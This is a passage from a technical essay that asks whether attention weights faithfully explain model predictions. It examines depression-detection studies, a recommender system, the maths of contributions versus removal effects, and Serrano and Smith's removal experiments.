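Most studies of mental illness label users as ill if they have posted a statement such as "I was diagnosed with depression". Sekulić and Strube trained a HAN on Reddit data labeled this way for nine disorders, with nine comparison users for each diagnosed one. It did better than simpler text classifiers on depression, ADHD, anxiety and bipolar disorder, but worse than at least one of them on the other five, for which there were fewer users. Its F1 score on depression was 68, against 59 for the best simpler model.

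Sekulić and Strube took the two words with the highest weights in each post and counted which came up most often, to see what the model relied on. The list includes "I", "my", "boyfriend", "pain" and "a therapist". Earlier research had found that depressed people use personal pronouns differently, and Sekulić and Strube took this overlap as a sign that such words are relevant for the HAN too. But "I" is one of the most common words on Reddit, and they didn't compare the list with how often each word occurs overall. They also ran no removal test, and they left to future work the post weights, which would matter most to someone reviewing a person's history.

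*Explainable depression detection with multi-aspect features using a hybrid deep learning model* (Zogan, Razzak and colleagues, 2022) combines a HAN over tweets with a second network for behavioural features such as posting times, emojis and topics. The combination raised accuracy from 84.4% to 89.5% on 4,208 Twitter users. As evidence of explainability, the paper shows the post weights for one depressed user. The tweet with the highest weight begins "One in four experience mental illness", a general statistic that a nurse or a campaigner could also have posted.

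Zogan and colleagues write that tweets with high attention weights "likely explain why a user is depressed". This confuses explaining the illness with explaining the model's prediction, and they test neither explanation. Their removal experiments drop whole groups of features, never individual tweets. The weights also don't cover the model's behavioural features, which include counts of depression symptoms and antidepressant names in the user's tweets. A tweet that mentions an antidepressant can therefore raise the predicted risk through these counts even if its attention weight is close to zero.

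Han, Mao and Cambria (2022), in *Hierarchical Attention Network for Explainable Depression Detection on Twitter*, use an encoder that never mixes information between tweets before pooling. The vector at each position therefore represents that tweet alone, which makes the design better suited to explanation in one respect. A second attention component weighs the metaphors that a program finds in the tweets. They report an average F1 score of 97.2% on users from the same original Twitter collection.

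Han and colleagues display the weights for two depressed users. One user's five highest-weighted tweets include complaints about a bad night and nerves before an interview, while most of the other's are about news such as police shootings and the death of Freddie Gray after his arrest in Baltimore. They state that the weights quantify how much each tweet and metaphor contributes to the predicted label, but they don't check this by removing tweets. The tweets and the metaphors also have separate softmaxes, so their weights are not on a common scale.

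This collection was built in a way that calls for extra caution. Its comparison users had never posted a tweet containing "depress", so the string alone identifies the class, much as "Posting" identified the atheism newsgroup. When Han and colleagues deleted that string and other explicit terms from all tweets, the F1 score on their validation data fell from 97.3% to 92.8%, so the model clearly doesn't depend on those terms alone. Still, a high weight on a tweet about depression could reflect how the researchers chose the comparison group as much as anything about the illness.

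Zhang and colleagues' system does most of its selection before it applies attention. It compares every post with short sentences based on a clinical questionnaire, such as "I feel sad" and "I always cry", and passes the 16 closest matches to a hierarchical model with BERT. This gave an F1 score of 70.3, compared with 43.2 when using the user's last 16 posts. In the one history they show, a post about starting antidepressants has a weight of 0.202, about three times an equal share, and a cheerful post about films has 0.021. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weights are useful as explanations, again without a removal test. The screening had already picked posts for their resemblance to symptoms, so the highlighted posts would tend to look sensible even if the attention weights were arbitrary.

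*On the Explainability of Automatic Predictions of Mental Disorders* (Uban, Chulvi and Rosso, 2021) used attention analysis alongside other techniques, including examining hidden layers and errors. In 2022, Uban and colleagues cited published doubts about attention and offered no attention weights as explanations. Instead, they removed one type of input at a time and retrained the model. For a model first trained on depression and then adapted to self-harm, the F1 score fell from 0.67 to 0.24 without the word sequences, to 0.42 without the word lists for emotions and psychological categories, and to 0.61 without function words such as "the" and "of". These results show which kinds of language help a model across many users, but a clinician can't use them to learn why the model flagged one person.

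### Removing posts until the prediction flips

Amini and Kosseim (2025) provide a more direct test in *From Posts to Predictions*. They note that few studies in this field have systematically assessed whether explanations reflect the model's decision process. They trained models to detect depression, anorexia, self-harm and pathological gambling from Reddit histories. A BERT variant adapted to mental health encodes the first 200 tokens of each post separately. Attentional pooling then combines the post vectors without a second encoder to mix them, so each weight corresponds to the text of one post.

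For every user whom the model classified as at risk, Amini and Kosseim removed the post with the highest weight, ran the model again, removed the next one, and continued until the decision flipped. The median share of a user's posts they had to remove was 1.0% for depression, 1.6% for self-harm, 3.2% for anorexia and 11.3% for gambling. After the flip, the prediction stayed at "without risk" as they removed more posts, apart from brief reversals for two users in the depression data. Predictions for users whom the model had classified as without risk never flipped.

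This is fairly strong evidence that the highest-weighted posts, taken together, drove these predictions. A weakness is that Amini and Kosseim didn't compare it with removing random posts, though a random 1% of a long history would rarely hold enough weight to change the outcome. A small percentage can mean that a few posts were very influential or that the user was just above the decision threshold, where a tiny change flips the prediction. A user far above the threshold needs a large change. Amini and Kosseim also chose the threshold, and when to stop training, using the test data.

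The results for users not at risk suggest a limit on what the weights can explain. If the model gives high weights mainly to posts that look like signs of illness, then a healthy user's highest-weighted posts are the most worrying ones that user wrote. Showing these posts would not explain why the model predicted no risk.

Amini and Kosseim's other test is less convincing. They trained a second model to reproduce the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. Its risk estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the originals by about 0.5 on average, and they take this as a sign that the original weights are faithful. But roughly 90% or more of the test users are not at risk, and the original model classifies over 95% of users correctly, so it presumably gives most of them a low risk. A second model that gave everyone a risk of 0 would therefore have been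 much closer to the original. Training apparently didn't find even this easy partial solution, so the second model's failure is poor evidence that different weights can't produce the same predictions.

### Views, clicks and purchases

Recommender systems also weigh long histories, but their weights usually depend partly on the candidate item. A cooking video someone once watched can get a high weight when the candidate is a recipe and a low one when it is a football clip. In *SlimPer*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit the models DIN (2018) and DIEN (2019) with introducing this target-aware attention. It makes the weights more relevant to a user who asks why the app recommended this item and not another.

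Meta currently uses SlimPer to rank posts and short videos on Instagram. The first versions used 4,000 or 5,000 events per user, and later ones use more than 10,000. For each pair of user and candidate post or video, the model keeps 64 vectors, which start out as information about the candidate. In every layer, it derives 16 queries from these vectors, compares each query with all the events in the user's history, and turns the results into softmax weights. It then compares the weighted sums with a set of templates and uses the match scores to update the 64 vectors. The version for short videos has seven of these layers.

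Wang and colleagues call the model inherently interpretable because its developers can list the past events with the highest weights for any recommendation. As evidence, they report that spot checks "confirm that attention weights align with ranking outputs", but they give no numbers and do not describe the checks. They also averaged the weights over 200 requests with 5,000 events each and found that the lowest layers spread their weight over about 4,000 events, the middle layers concentrate on the latest few hundred, and the upper layers on the latest 400 or so.

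The averages help explain the design by showing where the weight goes, but they don't establish that any event influenced a recommendation. Seven layers with 16 queries produce at least 112 sets of weights for each candidate, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how to merge them into one list of reasons. The choice could matter a great deal, because older events evidently help the model and a list based on the upper layers would leave most of them out. When the model predicted whether users would share a video, going from 2,000 to 5,000 events increased its advantage over the previous system from 0.51% to 0.80%, on a measure where Wang and colleagues consider 0.03% significant.

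An event's weight also covers neighbouring events, because the event's vector includes a summary of them, mainly of what the user did with them, such as liking or sharing. Other inputs summarise the same history separately, for instance as a list of the user's favourite creators or categories. If someone has watched hundreds of dog videos, the model may recommend another one because "dogs" is on that list, whatever weight each old video has. Deleting the top-listed events and ranking the candidates again would test the explanation and show users which past clicks they would have to undo to get different recommendations. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

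### When one post becomes the sign of an illness

A wrong explanation matters more for a suspected illness than for a recommended dog video, because it can mislead a clinician, a moderator or the person concerned. Amini and Kosseim's depression model found about 80 of the 98 at-risk users in its test set and wrongly flagged about 29 others. The softmax highlights posts whether or not the prediction is right, so each of those 29 people also has a post with the highest weight. If the weights work as the removal test suggests, that post will often be the saddest thing the person wrote, and a reviewer who sees it next to the alert may be more likely to believe the false alert.

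A sad post is weak evidence of depression. Zhang and colleagues point out that symptoms of depression tend to last, while healthy people can also feel depressed at times. Models that update their estimate after every post are therefore prone to false alarms over a single sad post. In the early-detection task that Zhang's team and others work on, a system can't withdraw an alert, since someone may already have acted on it.

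The person being classified may also want to object to the prediction. Suppose a system highlights their tweet of a statistic about mental illness, and they explain that they posted it for work. If the prediction depended on that tweet, their explanation should change the outcome. If it depended on forty other tweets or on the hours when they post, their explanation doesn't address the actual grounds, which remain hidden. Only a removal test on that person's own history can tell these cases apart.

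Even when such a test supports the weights, it rarely justifies singling out one post. The median of 1.0% for depression equals six posts in a history of 600, and for half of the flagged users a larger share had to be removed. A reviewer would learn more from the whole group of posts, along with the predicted risk before and after removing them. This would explain only the alert, and someone who can talk to the person would still have to judge whether they are ill.

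## What separates an attention weight from a contribution to the prediction

A sentence's contribution to a class score is its attention weight multiplied by a second factor, which depends on what the sentence vector contains. The second factor determines whether the sentence raises the score, lowers it or barely affects it, but a heat map of the weights omits it. In a HAN, the last step from sentence vectors to class scores is simple enough to calculate both factors exactly.

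### The score as a sum over sentences

Suppose the network chooses between two classes. A linear classifier does this with a list of learned numbers, the class direction $w$. It takes the dot product of $w$ and the document vector $v$ and predicts the first class if the result is positive and the second if it is negative. The document vector is the weighted sum of the contextualised sentence vectors $h_i$, so the score $y$ splits into one term per sentence:

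$$y = w^\top v = \sum_i a_i\,(w^\top h_i) = \sum_i a_i z_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention weight of sentence $i$, and $z_i$ is the projection of the sentence's vector on the class direction. One can think of $z_i$ as the score the document would get if sentence $i$ had all the weight. The sentence's contribution is the product $a_i z_i$, which, unlike the weight, can be negative.

The earlier review read, "The pasta was delicious. Our waiter forgot the drinks. Overpriced." Its sentence weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the restaurant uses the network to sort complaints, with positive scores for complaints about service and negative scores for complaints about prices. The pasta sentence is about neither and has a $z$ of 0.1, while the waiter sentence has 2.0 and "Overpriced" has −1.0.

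| Sentence | Weight | $z$ | Contribution | Change in score if removed | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pasta was delicious. | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | +0.69 | 1.25 |
| Our waiter forgot the drinks. | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| Overpriced. | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | +0.17 | 0.73 |

The contributions add up to a score of 0.56, which corresponds to a 64% probability that the complaint is about service. The pasta sentence has twice the weight of the waiter sentence but a tenth of the contribution. A reader could not tell from the weights that "overpriced" counts against the prediction.

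With more than two classes, each class has its own direction, so every sentence has a separate $z$ for each class. A network that predicts a rating from one to five stars has five sets of contributions for a review but only one set of sentence weights. The class probabilities depend on the differences between the class scores, so it is useful to compare a sentence's contribution to the predicted class with its contribution to another class.

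### What happens when a sentence is gone

The last two columns of the table come from a removal test. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran such tests on HANs by setting a sentence's weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 again. Without the rescaling, the document vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training, so the classifier's response might be unrepresentative. The rescaled weights are the same as those the softmax would give if it were computed without that sentence.

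If the removed sentence $k$ has weight $a_k$, the new score is $(y - a_k z_k)/(1 - a_k)$. Subtracting the old score gives the change:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{a_k\,(y - z_k)}{1 - a_k}$$

For the pasta sentence, this is 0.6 × (0.56 − 0.1) / 0.4, or 0.69. The score becomes negative and the decision flips only when the waiter sentence is removed.

The pasta sentence contributes slightly in favour of the prediction, yet removing it raises the score, and by more than removing either of the others changes it. The score rises because the pasta sentence's 60% of the weight goes to the other two sentences, which on their own would give a score of 1.25. A sentence contributes positively if its $z$ is above zero, but removing it raises the score if its $z$ is below the current score of 0.56. Any sentence with a $z$ between 0 and 0.56 therefore supports the prediction by the first measure and counts against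 it by the second.

Contributions and removal effects are both valid measures, but they answer different questions. The contributions add up to the current score, so they show how much of it comes from each sentence. A removal effect is how much the score would change without the sentence, which is closer to what people usually mean when they ask what changed the output. Removal effects don't add up to the score. If each one is multiplied by $1 - a_k$, the total is always zero, so it can't be true of every sentence in a review that removing it alone would lower the score. In a review that makes the same complaint in three equivalent sentences, all the contributions are positive and all the removal effects are zero.

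The effect of removing a sentence also depends on how a researcher removes it. Setting its attention weight to zero without rescaling the other weights subtracts exactly that sentence's contribution from the score. Deleting the sentence from the text and rerunning the network can give yet another result, because the encoder then produces different vectors for the remaining sentences.

Unlike removal effects with rescaling, contributions depend on where zero lies. Most classifiers add a constant, the bias, to each score. Because the weights add up to 1, adding 1 to every $z$ and subtracting 1 from the bias leaves the scores unchanged. In the example, the $z$ values would become 1.1, 3.0 and 0, and the contributions 0.66, 0.90 and 0. The pasta sentence would then appear to be a major reason for the prediction, and "Overpriced" would no longer appear to count against it, although the removal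 effects would stay the same. An explanation based on contributions should therefore state its zero point, which could be the average $z$ over many sentences.

### What gradients and LIME measure

If a weight rises by 0.01 and the other weights stay the same, the score changes by 0.01 times $z$. The gradient of the score with respect to a weight is therefore $z$, and the weight times the gradient is the contribution. Serrano and Smith ranked importance by the gradient and, separately, by this product, but they took the gradient of the predicted class's probability instead of its score. With two classes, this doesn't change the ranking.

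In the network, however, one weight can't rise alone, because raising a sentence's relevance score before the softmax takes weight away from all the others. The gradient of the score $y$ with respect to that relevance score is $a_k(z_k - y)$, which contains the same difference between $z_k$ and $y$ as the removal formula, with the sign reversed. For the three sentences, the gradient is −0.28, +0.43 and −0.16.

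This gradient also suggests why attention weights are often sensible. When the training label is "service", a training step tends to raise the relevance of sentences whose $z$ is above the current score and lower that of the rest. When the label is "prices", it does the opposite. Over many reviews, weight should move towards sentences with strongly positive or negative projections. But all documents share one context vector, and training can improve the predictions just as well by changing the sentence vectors. A high weight therefore suggests, but does not guarantee, that $z$ is far from zero.

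*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* derives the explanations that other methods give for a transformer with one layer, several attention heads and a linear classifier. The model's summary token has a similar role to the HAN's context vector. For one head, the gradient with respect to a word's embedding has two parts. The first is the word's attention weight times a fixed vector, because changing the embedding changes the vector that the network weighs. The second contains $a_t(z_t - y)$, because changing the embedding also changes the word's relevance and so redistributes the weights. The gradient is therefore partly proportional to the weight, which may explain some of the correlation that researchers find between the two.

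The second result concerns LIME, which works from the classifier's outputs for many altered copies of the text. With enough copies and a long text, LIME's coefficient for a word in a one-head model approaches

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\left(a_t z_t - a'_t z'_t\right)$$

where $a'_t$ and $z'_t$ belong to the "unknown" token that LIME puts in the word's place. The coefficient is thus 1.5 times the difference between the word's contribution and that of its replacement. LIME never sees the weights or vectors, yet in this model it roughly recovers their product.

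The derivation assumes that the text fills only a small part of the positions covered by the softmax, so replacing a word hardly changes the other weights. In a three-sentence review, replacing a sentence would change the other sentences' weights considerably, and LIME's coefficients would probably be closer to removal effects.

The paper counts it in LIME's favour that a word with a $z$ of zero gets no credit, whatever its attention weight, because the later layer cancels the word's influence. This is right for contributions, but a sentence with a $z$ of zero still affects the score by taking attention weight from the other sentences. If such a sentence has a weight of 0.6, removing it and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one would raise a document's score from 0.56 to 1.4.

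These formulas are exact or nearly exact only for a linear classifier. If another non-linear layer follows the pooling, the score no longer splits into separate terms. Weight times gradient is then an approximation that holds for small changes, and removing a sentence is a large change.

### From sentence weights to word weights

Suppose a model pools words into sentences and sentences into a document, with no encoder between the two steps. Each sentence vector is a weighted sum of word vectors, so the score is

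$$y = \sum_i \sum_t a_i\,\alpha_{it}\,z_{it}$$

where $\alpha_{it}$ is the word's weight within its sentence and $z_{it}$ the projection of its vector. In this case, the products of word and sentence weights are exact shares of the document vector, 30% for "delicious" and 10% for "Overpriced". The contributions still depend on the projections.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a model of clinic visits around this property. They used it to predict heart failure from records that list diagnoses, drugs and procedures as codes. Each visit's vector is simply the sum of its codes' embeddings. Recurrent networks read the visits from latest to earliest, but only to compute the weights. One of them produces an ordinary attention weight $a_j$ for each visit, and the other a list $\beta_j$ of numbers between −1 and 1, which rescales each entry of the visit's vector. The contribution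 of code $k$ in visit $j$ is then

$$a_j\,w^\top(\beta_j \odot e_k)$$

where $e_k$ is the code's embedding. Choi and colleagues note that the visit weight by itself reveals which visit is influential "but not why". Two codes from the same visit share the same $a_j$ and $\beta_j$, yet one can raise the predicted risk while the other lowers it. The formula holds all the weights fixed, however. Deleting a code would also change the weights of other visits, because the recurrent networks take in the whole record, so even this exact contribution isn't a removal effect.

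Multiplying the weights no longer works in a HAN, because it has a recurrent encoder between the two levels. A simplified sentence encoder might make each contextualised vector from 60% of the sentence's own vector and 20% of each of the other two. The pasta sentence then makes up 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 44% of the document vector. The waiter sentence makes up 32%, and "Overpriced" 24%, although its attention weight is only 10%. "Delicious" has half of the pasta sentence's share, or 22%, so "Overpriced" now has a larger share than "delicious". Multiplying the weights gave it only a third of the share of "delicious".

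A real GRU mixes sentences in proportions that depend on their content, and its tanh function is nonlinear, so the result doesn't divide into exact shares for each sentence. The word weights have the same problem within each sentence.

### When a word's signal sits at another position

Mixing also affects the sentence contributions in the table. The 0.60 is the contribution of the vector at the waiter sentence's *position*, and some of it may come from neighbouring sentences. If the next sentence in the review had been just "Twice.", the network would have needed information from the waiter sentence to interpret it. A high weight on "Twice." might then mostly reflect the information about the forgotten drinks.

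So setting a weight to zero doesn't fully remove a sentence. In the simplified encoder, the waiter sentence would still make up 20% of the document vector with a weight of zero, because it makes up a fifth of each of the other two vectors. Serrano and Smith chose this kind of removal to test the attention layer separately from the encoder. They suspected that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words over many positions, and their comparison of encoders supports this.

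Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far this mixing goes in BERT. They used gradients to estimate how sensitive the vector at each position is to each input word, and converted the results into shares. A position's own word had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, 30% of positions depended more on another word than on their own.

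Brunner and colleagues trained a linear transformation that could still identify the original word from the last layer's vector in 93% of cases. So "pasta" is a fair label for a position, but it is misleading if it implies that the vector contains information only about that word.

A model can store information it uses for a prediction on tokens that mean nothing by themselves, such as commas. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave a language model short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both get an invitation. The model then completed a sentence about how one of them feels, and the researchers measured how strongly it preferred the right word, "excited" or "nervous", to the other. They kept the attention weights fixed and swapped in vectors from a story with the opposite preferences.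 Swapping the vectors of a phrase like "John hates parties" together with its comma reduced the model's preference for the right word by 75%. Swapping the phrase without the comma reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%.

The punctuation mattered more when the final question was further from the statements about parties. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them when the question followed soon after the statements, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each statement. Tigges and colleagues also tested correctly classified film reviews that contained commas. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 62% when they erased the sentiment information from every token, and to 82% when they erased it only from the commas.

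The experiments used language models that process text from left to right, so a comma can hold information about the phrase before it but not about what follows. A hierarchical classifier may store sentiment elsewhere. Still, the experiments suggest that when a heat map highlights a comma, the vector at that position may carry the relevant information.

### The length and direction of the weighted vector

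Transformer researchers also noticed that attention weights leave out the vectors they multiply, and started with the length of those vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of an attention head as a sum of transformed vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. They proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. By this measure, a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 counts for less (0.05) than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 (0.2).

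The difference was largest for the separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph in BERT's input. Earlier studies had found that this token receives very high attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that its vectors tend to be short where its weights are high, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancel out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, while the attention weights hardly depended on word frequency. BERT thus reduces the contribution of words like "the" through their vectors rather than their weights, and a heat map of the weights would not show this.

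A test on German-to-English translation gave further support. The researchers used attention to guess which German word each English word came from, then compared the guesses with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using the attention weights and 25.0% using the lengths of the weighted vectors.

But a length has no sign, and it ignores the class. Suppose the sentence vectors in the review have two entries, and only the second affects the class score:

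- The pasta sentence is (3.0, 0.1).
- The waiter sentence is (0.5, 2.0).
- "Overpriced" is (0.2, −1.0).

The lengths of the weighted vectors are 1.80, 0.62 and 0.10. The pasta sentence leads by more on this measure than it does on attention weight, because its vector is long in a direction that has no effect on the classifier's output.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also account for direction. Their measure multiplies the attention weight by the vector's length relative to the output's and by the cosine of the angle between the two. It is negative for a vector that points against the output, and the values add up to 1. In the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, they found that the first token of the text received 71% of the attention on average but contributed only 14% to the output.

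Across all tokens, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variation in contributions. Leaving out the first token raised this to 45%. With that token still left out, the weight times the vector's length explained 58%, and the weight times the cosine explained 83%. For tokens after the first, direction therefore matters more than length, at least in this model.

The first token also shows that removing a token can matter even when its contribution is small. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank its vector towards zero, the model's predictions of the text became steadily worse. The vector points slightly against those of the other tokens, and they argue that it cancels the accumulated effect of many small, uninformative weights.

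Their measure describes the output of an attention layer, and later layers may use only part of that output. In the two-entry example, the measure attributes 85% of the document vector to the pasta sentence and 15% to the waiter sentence, but the waiter sentence contributes ten times as much as the pasta sentence to the class score. Measuring a sentence's contribution to the prediction requires projecting its contribution to the vector onto the class direction.

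### Tracing weights back through the layers

The calculation that gave the three sentences 44%, 32% and 24% of the document vector is a small example of attention rollout. Abnar and Zuidema apply rollout to transformers, using attention weights in place of the invented mixing proportions. Their other method, attention flow, limits each path to its smallest weight instead of multiplying the weights along it, so a path with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 counts as 0.5. Flow takes far more computation, and doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by about 16, compared with 4 for rollout.

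The single-layer results fit the idea that mixing is the problem. In the first layer, each position still holds only its own word, so the weight on a position applies to that word alone. In the model that predicts singular or plural verbs, the summary token's raw first-layer weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the effects of blanking out words, almost as high as rollout's 0.71 at the top layer. The correlation was 0.10 in the second layer and −0.11 in the third.

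Rollout rests on the assumption, however, that each layer takes half of a vector from attention and keeps the other half. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the lengths of the vectors involved and found that other words accounted for only 19% of the result per layer in BERT and 16% in RoBERTa. Small differences of this kind grow over many layers. If a position keeps half of its vector in each of twelve layers, 0.02% of the original is left at the end, and if it keeps 81%, about 8% is left. Rollout therefore probably overstates the mixing in these models. (Vector lengths are not exact shares, so the 8% is only a rough guide.)

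*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) argues that information weakens as it passes through the many layers of a deep language model, and that rollout adds up so many of these weak paths that the result blurs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that rollout scores in language models shared at most 5% of their variance with the average or the maximum of the raw attention weights.

Even with perfect mixing proportions, rollout would leave out $z$. It multiplies attention weights together, so its scores are never negative and are the same for every class. Applied to the restaurant review without a sentence encoder, it would return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and still rank the pasta sentence first. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proposes a class-specific alternative that combines the attention layers with gradients and relevance scores. It also criticises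 Abnar and Zuidema for not testing their methods on data where the relevant words are known independently of the model. This objection matters little for faithfulness, since blanking out words tests the model itself.

Rollout can still work well where the weights happen to follow the evidence. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested it on transformers that detect defects in images, by deleting the highest-ranked parts first and recording how quickly the model's confidence fell. On one dataset, rollout scored 0.221 and a random order scored 0.480, where lower is better. On another, rollout did worse than a method that covers parts of the image at random and observes the output.

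## Removing attended sentences and words from a trained model

A sentence can have most of the attention weight but contribute little to the class score, as the pasta sentence did. Serrano and Smith used removal tests on HANs and simpler variants to examine how often this happens in trained networks. Their results are probably still the most direct evidence about the sentence weights of hierarchical models.

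### Zeroing weights in the final attention layer

Serrano and Smith run a document through a trained model, then zero one or more weights in the last attention layer, rescale the others as in the restaurant example, and run the classification layer again. The contextualised vectors stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the new weights alone.

They measure the change in two ways. One is whether the decision flips. The other is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class probabilities $p$ before the removal and $q$ after it:

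$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{m_c}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). It doesn't depend on the direction of the change. In the restaurant example, removing the pasta sentence raises the probability of "service" from 64% to 78%, and removing the waiter sentence lowers it to 49%. The divergence is about 0.012 in both cases, but only the second removal changes the model's decision.

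The tests cover four collections. Yahoo questions and answers are classified into ten topics and average 6.2 sentences. IMDB film reviews have ten possible ratings and average 16.2 sentences. Amazon and Yelp reviews have five possible ratings and average 4.3 and 7.0 sentences, respectively. For each collection, the researchers trained hierarchical models and "flat" ones, which pool all the words of a document in a single step. Both kinds came in three versions, one with bidirectional GRUs as in the original HAN, one with convolutions over windows of three and five units, and one with no encoder, for a total of 24 models.

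In the hierarchical models, the units removed are sentences, because the last attention layer weighs sentences. In the flat models they are words.

### Removing one sentence

The first test compared the effects of removing the sentence with the highest weight and removing another sentence chosen at random. Removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the class probabilities more in the vast majority of documents. In the other documents, the two sentences usually had similar weights. But the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4.

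The table shows how often the decision flipped in the hierarchical models with GRUs, as a percentage of documents with at least two sentences.

| Collection | Only removing the top sentence flips | Only removing the random sentence flips | Each removal flips | Neither flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
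| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight flipped 9% to 14% of decisions, two to five times as many as removing a random sentence. When only one of the two removals flipped the decision, it was the removal of the highest-weighted sentence in 74% of cases on Amazon and up to 90% on IMDB. So the weights carry information about a sentence's importance.

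Serrano and Smith found the last column "somewhat startling", since most of these documents have few sentences. However, the column includes documents where no single sentence's removal would have flipped the decision, and these are not evidence against the weights. The only evidence against them comes from documents where removing one sentence would have flipped the decision but a different sentence had the highest weight.

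In the paper's appendix, Serrano and Smith repeated the test with the sentence that has the highest attention weight times gradient, a measure that takes account of what the sentence vector contains. Removing that sentence flipped 10.8% of decisions on Yahoo, 18.4% on IMDB, 15.0% on Amazon and 14.0% on Yelp. Removing the top sentence by attention weight alone flipped between 69% and 85% as many. Most of the unchanged decisions in the table are therefore weak evidence against attention, because the better-informed choice of sentence also left most of them unchanged.

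The true ceiling may be somewhat higher than these figures. Finding it would require removing each sentence in turn, which means rerunning one small layer 4 to 16 times for an average document, but the paper does not report such a count. *Reading Why* (2026) compares rankings with a ceiling for three transformers. Counting only the flips caused by removing the top-ranked word, attention reached 45% to 61% of the ceiling, and a version of attention times gradient reached 60% to 72%.

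### Removing sentences until the decision flips

If several sentences support a prediction, a test has to remove them together. Serrano and Smith therefore removed units from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision flipped, and recorded what fraction they had removed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four rankings:

- The first follows the attention weights, from high to low.
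- Another follows the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight.
- A third multiplies each weight by its gradient.
- The last is random.

In the restaurant example, the pasta sentence has the highest attention weight. Removing it makes the prediction of "service" more certain, and the decision changes only after the waiter sentence is also removed. The waiter sentence ranks first by both the gradient and the product, so with either ranking, removing one sentence is enough to change the decision.

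Removing units in order of attention weight usually flipped the model's decision sooner than removing them in random order, but in many cases it took far more removals than either gradient-based ranking. Of the 24 models, 16 have an encoder. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. These comparisons exclude documents with only one unit and those whose decision never changed, even when a vector of zeros replaced the last remaining unit.

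Removing the vector ranked first by gradient flipped more decisions than removing the one ranked first by attention in all four hierarchical models with GRUs, but fewer in 14 of the 24 models overall. Any advantage the gradient ranking had in those 14 therefore came from later removals. A vector can point strongly towards the predicted class but have so little attention weight that removing it has little effect. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight avoids this problem, and its first choice flipped more decisions than attention's in every model.

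There is a mathematical reason for the product's success. Suppose $m_i$ is the lead that the predicted class would have over one rival class if sentence $i$ had all the weight. If $K$ is the set of sentences still present, the lead after the removals is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in K} a_i m_i}{\sum_{i \in K} a_i}$$

The denominator is positive, so the rival overtakes exactly when the numerator becomes negative. Removing the sentences with the largest $a_i m_i$ first achieves this with the fewest removals. With two classes and no bias term in the classifier, weight times gradient gives the same order, so no other ranking can flip the decision sooner. With more classes, the gradient averages the leads over all rivals, weighted by their probabilities, so the order is only approximately the best.

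Serrano and Smith didn't compute the smallest flipping sets, because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of units. But their classification layer is linear, so the formula lets us find the smallest set by sorting the sentences by $a_i m_i$ for each rival class and keeping the shortest list of removals. This takes nine sorts for ten classes. It would have shown how far each ranking was from the optimum, as well as which one was better.

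The weights were bound to do worse than the best ranking because they leave out $m_i$. The experiment shows that this omission often matters in models trained on real documents.

### How much depends on the encoder

Removals had much larger effects in models without an encoder. The table shows the percentage of the hierarchical models' decisions that flipped when Serrano and Smith removed the top-weighted sentence, with the percentage for a random sentence in brackets.

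| Collection | GRU | Convolution | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 9.2 (1.8) | 4.5 (3.3) | 20.7 (6.2) |
| IMDB | 14.4 (3.6) | 18.1 (6.0) | 41.4 (9.9) |
| Amazon | 10.3 (5.4) | 17.5 (9.8) | 39.6 (19.8) |
| Yelp | 10.4 (3.4) | 14.4 (7.3) | 26.4 (13.6) |

The fraction of units that had to be removed to change the prediction also fell sharply in models without an encoder. In these models, ranking units by attention was generally at least as efficient as ranking them by gradient, although ranking by the product of the two was often more efficient still. Models without an encoder were also less accurate, with the hierarchical ones scoring 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points below those with GRUs.

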